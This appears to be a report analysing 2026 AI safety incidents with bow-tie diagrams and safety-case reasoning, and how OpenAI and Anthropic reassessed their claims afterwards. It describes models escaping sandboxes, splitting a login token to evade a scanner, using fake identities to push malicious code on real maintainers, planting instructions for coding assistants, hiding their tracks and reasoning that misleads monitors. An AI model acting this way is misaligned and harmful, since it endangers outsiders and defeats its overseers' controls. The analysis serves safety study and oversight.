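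The loss of control in the middle of the bow tie is an agent acting against people or systems outside the test. AISI's reports don't include a safety case, so the last column of the table lists claims that the test's safety would have depended on.

| Result | Barrier | Position | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off by design | Limits on internet access | Preventive | Agents will use the open internet only for legitimate parts of their task. |
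| Switched off by design | The developers' filters against hacking | Preventive | The other barriers are strong enough without the filters. |
| Failed | The model's own restraint | Preventive | The model stays within the scope of its task. |
| Failed | Checks on the task instructions | Preventive | Agents can solve every task by a permitted route. |
| Held, but late | Security monitoring and staff response | Recovery | Staff will stop a dangerous run before it can do harm. |
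| Held | Code review by the project's maintainers | Recovery | None that AISI could have relied on |
| Held | The sandbox around AISI's other systems | On a different bow tie | Agents can't get into AISI's other systems. |
| Never present | Live monitoring of each test | Preventive | General security monitoring is enough. |
| Never present | An instruction to leave outsiders alone | Preventive | The model needs no such instruction. |

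AISI had a good reason to switch off the first two barriers, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. But removing a barrier makes the argument rely more on those that remain. AISI had judged this acceptable for earlier models and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The models' growing ability was a degradation factor for every barrier in the test. A trigger that reopened the first claim whenever AISI received a more capable model would have applied before the test began, without needing an incident.

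The failed checks on the instructions explain only part of the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 received flawed instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them. But in some other runs, an agent went out of bounds even though its instructions allowed the intended solution. Correcting the instructions would therefore remove one threat but wouldn't restore the claim about the model's restraint.

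AISI's staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started on 25 July and the alert did not come until 28 July. The alert came only because the agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent on an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. The claim that AISI can stop a dangerous run in time therefore needs reopening, even though the barrier eventually worked.

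The maintainers' review was effective but fails the third test for a barrier, since AISI had no way to check beforehand how carefully strangers would read code, and it can't count on the next maintainer being as careful. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". An incident that ends well because of a safeguard like this doesn't support any claim in the safety case.

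The sandbox belongs on a different bow tie because it protected AISI's own systems, while the agents reached outsiders through a connection that AISI had left open. AISI wrote in August that no agent had tried to break out of the sandbox. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic later examined eight other runs and found that in six of them Mythos 5 had repeatedly tried to guess the password to the evaluation computer. That computer may have been inside the sandbox, in which case AISI's statement would still be correct, but a reviewer should check this before treating the sandbox claim as unaffected.

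### What the replays ruled out

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so perhaps it would have stopped if it had been told they were real. If so, AISI could repair the restraint barrier by giving models better information.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. In a long task, software periodically replaces the model's working record with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They tested nine levels, from no added facts to 16, and ran each level 25 times. In each run, the model continued for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person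 and whether it was within scope.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking. Even with all 16 facts, it continued in all 25 runs, which puts the true rate above about 89% with 95% confidence. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

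Missing information alone therefore cannot explain the behaviour, at least from that point in the run. The result is a rebutting defeater for any claim that Mythos 5 leaves people alone once it has good evidence that they are real. The missing instruction might have reduced failures from 25 in 25 to 3 in 25, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, so the instruction would be a weak barrier. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an instruction would normally appear in the prompt, where a model might take it more seriously than in a summary. But Mythos 5 ignored a prohibition in its instructions in seven of the 10 flawed runs, although it may have guessed that the prohibition was a mistake.

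Anthropic's own replays suggest that timing matters. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

| Where the replay started | Original record | Record edited to mention real people |
|---|---|---|
| Early, before the attack | Began the attack in 83% of replays | Began it in 13% |
| Midway or late in the attack | Stopped in 2% | Stopped in 5% |

Anthropic hypothesizes that an attack gains a kind of "momentum". AISI's replays fit this pattern because they started when the attack was already under way. The two experiments aren't quite comparable, because in the early replays Anthropic edited the model's own reasoning to say that its actions might harm real people, whereas AISI added facts to a summary. If timing is the explanation, a warning works much better as a preventive barrier than as a recovery barrier.

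Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how general the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in between 0% and 8%. The reasons models gave for holding back matter as much as these rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but mainly because it saw practical obstacles, so its score supports a claim about those obstacles far more than one about the model's restraint. Opus 5 rarely delivered the code, and the main reason it gave was that doing so would be harmful or out of scope.

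Newer Anthropic models did much better in both organisations' experiments. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the models recognised that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of these runs, while the newer models considered it much more often. The claim that newer models have more restraint therefore faces an undercutting defeater.

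The same findings bear on different claims in Anthropic's August risk report. Its second claim is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and its fifth is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from such misalignment. An appendix describes the safeguards, including sandboxes, code reviews and monitors. Mythos 5's behaviour at AISI is evidence about the second claim. It is much weaker evidence about the fifth, because AISI's test didn't use Anthropic's internal safeguards. A bow tie linking each safeguard in the appendix to the claim it supports would make this difference easier to see.

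### Three barriers and a shared cause

A safety case with several barriers usually relies on the barriers failing independently. If a test has three barriers that each fail independently 1 time in 100, the chance that all three fail on the same attempt is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million.

Now suppose a shared cause also disables two of the barriers once in 1,000 attempts, leaving only the third, which fails 1 time in 100. The shared cause adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 10 in a million, and raises the total about elevenfold. The next table shows what happens if the company then improves its barriers, or if the shared cause affects all three.

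| Situation | Attempts that get past all three barriers, per million |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 1 |
| A shared cause disables two of them once in 1,000 attempts | 11 |
| The same, after making the two linked barriers ten times as reliable in other respects | 10 |
| The same, after making only the third barrier ten times as reliable | 1.1 |
| A shared cause disables all three once in 1,000 attempts | 1,001 |

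Improving the two linked barriers achieves almost nothing, because the shared cause still disables them. The company would do better to improve the third barrier or remove the link.

Testing the barriers one at a time is unlikely to expose the link, because the link would raise each barrier's failure rate only from 1% to about 1.1%. The company has to test them together and count how often both fail. In 3,000 joint tests, it should expect 0.3 double failures if the barriers are independent and 3.3 if they share this cause. Seeing no double failures would be fairly good evidence against the link, since there would be only about a 4% chance of that if the barriers shared the cause.

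The barriers in AISI's test had at least one shared cause of failure, the decision to measure the models' full ability. That decision removed both the limits on internet access and the filters against hacking. Multiplying the failure rates of those two barriers, as if they failed independently, would have given a very small probability that didn't apply to the test.

Another possible shared cause is the model's own reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's invalid reasons about whether its targets were real always favoured the conclusion that they were simulated. For example, it took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers have one. Reasoning like this can defeat the model's restraint and mislead a monitor that reads it. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's offline monitor would probably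 not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also says the safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have flagged the behaviour at AISI immediately. Both statements could be true, since they concern different safeguards and different incidents. But AISI had switched the filters off, so its incident is no direct evidence that they would have worked.

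A monitor that reads only a model's actions would be more independent of the model's reasoning, but it might be less effective. Such a monitor missed many of Mythos 5.2's simpler escapes in AISI's later sandbox tests. A company could run both kinds of monitor, but it should test them together before multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often both would fail.

### Where the diagram misleads

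In a bow tie, a threat meets each barrier once, in order. That suits an overflowing tank better than an agent that can try again. If a barrier fails 1 time in 100 and the agent can make 100 attempts, its chance of getting through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 100 attempts at each of three such barriers in turn, its chance of passing all three is about 25%, compared with one in a million if it gets only one attempt at each. These figures hold only if attempts succeed or fail independently and nobody stops the agent after a failure. A barrier that raises an alarm and ends the run therefore protects far better than one that only blocks each attempt.

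Consequences can also become new threats. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. The harm from one run made later runs more dangerous, which a left-to-right diagram can't easily represent.

A capable model can also try to defeat several barriers at once. In the worst run, Mythos 5 got around GitHub's sign-up checks, used a fake identity to pressure the human reviewers and planted instructions for AI coding assistants. When someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An accidental hazard such as a fuel spill involves no deliberate deception, so an analyst who rates each barrier against accidental failures will overestimate how well the barriers work against an agent like this, even if they are otherwise independent.

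In its October account of the investigation, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A bow-tie analysis that meets this requirement would not count the model's restraint as a barrier. If a model then turned out to lack restraint, the argument for the test's safety would still hold, and only claims about the model would need to be reopened. AISI's requirement is harder to apply to a product, because an agent that works for customers usually needs some access to the outside world.

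The barriers in a bow tie also reflect what the analysts expect. AISI gave its agents internet access to download tools and did not anticipate that they would use it against real people. It hadn't been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed an instruction to leave outsiders alone. A bow tie drawn on 24 July would probably have omitted that instruction and might have had no line for an agent that deceives a stranger.

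## What developers reopened after the incidents of 2026

AI developers' frameworks mostly let the developer decide whether an incident calls for a reassessment, so how developers act after incidents is a better guide to when they will reassess than the frameworks' wording. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents that contradicted claims they had relied on. Both stopped some of their work in response, in one case on the same day, but said much less about which claims had turned out to be false.

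### A pause before the Hugging Face breach

The best public example of a developer reopening a claim is an episode at OpenAI that predates the Hugging Face breach. The company had given some staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two of the model's failures.

In one incident, an OpenAI model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running.

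OpenAI concluded that its tests had not captured this behaviour, and that controls that check one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. It paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that covers the whole session. Before giving staff limited access again, it replayed some of the earlier situations to check that the new safeguards worked. This is close to an ideal reassessment, because OpenAI worked out which evidence had failed, replaced it and tested the repair. It did not cite a framework as its reason for the reassessment.

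Luck affected the severity ratings here too. OpenAI rated every action that the new safeguards missed as low severity. One was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on the machine, but it timed out.

OpenAI seems to have applied the lesson narrowly. A model that breaks out of a sandbox is evidence about sandboxes as well as the model, yet OpenAI's hacking tests still relied on isolation in July. The sandboxes may have been different kinds, but a reviewer looking for every claim that depended on isolation would have found the hacking tests quickly.

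OpenAI published its account on 20 July, several weeks after it began restoring access. The account gave no dates for the failures or the pause and didn't name who ordered the pause. Other contestants had seen the GitHub post and used its method in their own entries, presumably without knowing that the post resulted from a sandbox escape.

### The August pause

On the day that account came out, OpenAI worked out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided separately when each kind of work could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on 18 August, when its largest planned training run was still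 on hold.

OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down. On 7 August it had determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while the model is still in development. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

It is hard to tell which of the two events stopped which work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that it would slow or stop unsafe work "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework". If Astra's ability caused the pause, a capability threshold written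 in advance worked as intended. If the breach caused it, OpenAI was using its own judgement, because that threshold covers what a model can do, not whether a sandbox has failed.

Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI didn't say in its August post whether the group recommended the pause. A newspaper had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes both positions.

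OpenAI's new monitoring rule is more precise than anything in the framework. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to treat the alert as real and pause the run. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. But the rule only covers when to stop a run, and doesn't require anyone to find out which safety claim the alert contradicts.

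OpenAI also decided to rewrite the Preparedness Framework itself, a much bigger and slower step than reopening one claim. Most of the document dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that the test would be whether the new version made the emergency safeguards permanent.

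### The September pause

In August OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new controls so that no single compromise would let a model reach the internet. On 20 September, 33 days later, a research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

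If that one gap was enough, the escape was a rebutting defeater for the August statement. The kill switch's failure contradicted a separate claim, that staff can stop a run when they need to. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported. OpenAI later tied the pause to the escape five days earlier. That makes the disclosure a much less likely cause than the timing of the announcement suggested, although outsiders have only the company's word for the date.

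On 16 September, OpenAI also disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). On 28 September, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had concerns. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's increased persistence against unauthorised behaviour. It had seen the same combination in its long-running model months earlier, so it may have known what to look for.

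### From pauses to safety cases

OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training on 28 September, during the pause. In November, it announced that it had introduced safety cases and would require one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access.

The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes two more of the November measures. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. When staff order a halt to a research job, the model's output stops within 35 seconds.

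These measures directly address both of the September failures. The automatic stop is a good operational trigger because it is tied to an observable event and takes effect before anyone can dispute it. If it had existed in May, it would have stopped the first training run that reached the internet, provided that monitoring detected the access.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a safety case for any particular training run, so when an escape stops a run, outsiders can't check whether the company reopens its containment claim or just fixes the gap and restarts.

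### Anthropic's October disclosures

In August, Anthropic argued instead that it had no need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to its 186-page Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That argument depends on the safeguards holding, so evidence that they weren't should have reopened it.

The August report was partly a reassessment, since recent incidents had led Anthropic to raise its risk rating. It also disclosed several lapses by the company. thezvi lists them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. So scheduled reports can reveal defeaters even when the policy has no trigger for incidents. But the August report covered events only up to 15 July, ten days before Claude Mythos 5 began attacking outsiders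 in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

More evidence came in October, when Anthropic described several unintended actions by its models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts two of them:

- A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.
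- A model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

The visa applications contradict any claim that models in practice environments act only on practice systems. The model filed some in May and was still filing them in August, which suggests that nobody had noticed the earlier ones or that the response to them hadn't worked. As far as is known, the police tip caused little lasting harm, but it undermines Anthropic's August argument more than the visa applications do. Anthropic's safeguards can hardly have been working as intended if it took about two months to notice that a model had contacted the police.

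Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, and it published an assessment of Mythos 5's conduct in the UK test. After separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, it had suspended some tests and paused its riskier training environments. But neither the October disclosures nor the UK test appears to have led to a revised Risk Report or an off-cycle analysis under its policy, which doesn't require either after an incident.

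The government reacted faster than Anthropic's reporting cycle. A White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Within days, three federal agencies published guidance that defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also included near misses, and asked developers to find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. This guidance is much closer to a claim-based trigger than California's threshold of deaths and damage, but following it is voluntary.

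Meta has also disclosed that its models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek. Its framework may have required it to update a preparedness report afterwards, but it doesn't appear to have said whether it did. No similar incident at Google appears to be public, so nobody outside the company knows how it would use its optional clause on updating safety cases.

### The episodes side by side

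| Event | When the developer knew | What it paused or changed | Time taken | First public account | Framework cited as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model leaves its sandbox | Not public | Staff access, tests and monitoring | Not public | 20 July | No |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 20 July | Risky research runs, some training, research security | 2 weeks for the training pause | 21 July | Unclear |
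| Astra may have reached the Critical level | 7 August | Security and monitoring during development | 25 days to confirm the rating | 18 August | Yes |
| An OpenAI model reaches the internet in training | 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | 25 September | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra falls short of OpenAI's standard | Not public | The release | Not public | 28 September | None known |
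| Anthropic's models reach real systems in its cybersecurity tests | Not public | Some tests and training, and the August risk rating | Not public | By August | None known |
| Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in the UK test | Not public | An assessment of the model's conduct | Under 3 months | August | None known |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications | Not public | Not public | Not public | October | None known |
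| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to the police | Late September | Not public | Not public | October | None known |

The public accounts don't appear to identify who made any of these decisions. Only the event about capability clearly led a developer to cite its framework, and it was also the only event for which the framework had a specific threshold.

### What METR could see

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments with access to non-public material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, it considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

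METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

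An outsider can't tell from the overall rating whether a claim supporting it has failed. If limited capability is enough to keep the risk low, the rating can stay the same while the claims about monitoring and alignment lose their support. The argument would then rest on an inability claim, which will get weaker with every new generation of models. Anthropic's policy of extra analysis for a significantly more capable model is a sensible trigger for reviewing that claim, but not for reviewing the claims about monitoring.

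An outsider who read only the public report would also have overestimated the monitoring. METR found the defeaters in examples that were withheld from the public but that Anthropic chose to share with METR. Anthropic deserves credit for sharing them, since it could have avoided the criticism by sharing less. There may be good reasons to withhold such examples from the public, because they could show attackers or future models how to get past a monitor.

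Earlier reviews show that outside criticism can change a document even without an incident. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic sent it a revised version on 3 March. In May, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of a section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, because it expected Anthropic to revise the text. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In both cases, METR promised a further review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. Anthropic's policy has no such trigger for reassessment after incidents.

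OpenAI is trying a similar arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first outside groups to work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The assessors will be able to check incidents against safety cases if they can see both the incident logs and the safety cases themselves. Outsiders have sometimes had only one of these. In September, Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, but Transluce had no safety case to compare that with.

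### Prompt judgement or public pressure?

A defender of the developers could say that they reassessed promptly and didn't need a precise trigger. OpenAI restricted its long-running model before the public knew anything was wrong. It stopped training on the day of the September escape and told the public five days later. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for an incident among customers. A fixed list of triggers probably wouldn't have sped up any of these decisions, and it might have missed the split login token.

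Discretion also has a practical justification, because a full investigation is expensive. Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At $10 million, and with a 1% chance that a claim is false, an investigation is worth doing only if missing the problem would cost more than $1 billion. (A first look would cost far less.)

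A critic could reply that the companies mostly acted after events became public or embarrassing. OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face incident was widely known. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes the resignations and viral warnings from former researchers that preceded OpenAI's September disclosures. OpenAI didn't disclose the summer's incidents on government websites until late September.

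OpenAI responded differently to two similar failures. On 26 May, agents in training reached the internet without permission. A team noticed at around that time, but the hacking tests went ahead in the following weeks. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI stopped its most advanced training the same day. Neither failure was public when the company responded, so publicity about the failure itself can't explain the difference. The Hugging Face breach happened between the two failures. OpenAI may have stopped training in September because it had learned from the breach or because it feared another scandal, and the dates fit both explanations.

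The dates therefore support each reading for a different kind of decision. When OpenAI paused work, it usually did so soon after learning of a problem, at least from July onwards. Changes to its published rules, and disclosures by both OpenAI and Anthropic, came later and often under pressure. Apart from OpenAI's account of its long-running model and Anthropic's new risk rating, little public evidence shows whether either company reopened the claims that the incidents contradicted.

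The public evidence also probably makes developers look better than they are, because they choose most of what goes into it. Suppose a developer has 30 incidents that each contradict a safety claim, but reopens the claim after only three of them and publishes those three. An outsider sees a reassessment for every incident and doesn't know about the other 27. Even a developer with nothing to hide has legal reasons for saying little. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed, and when engineers knew about it, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A written finding that a safety claim was false would be even more useful in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write one.
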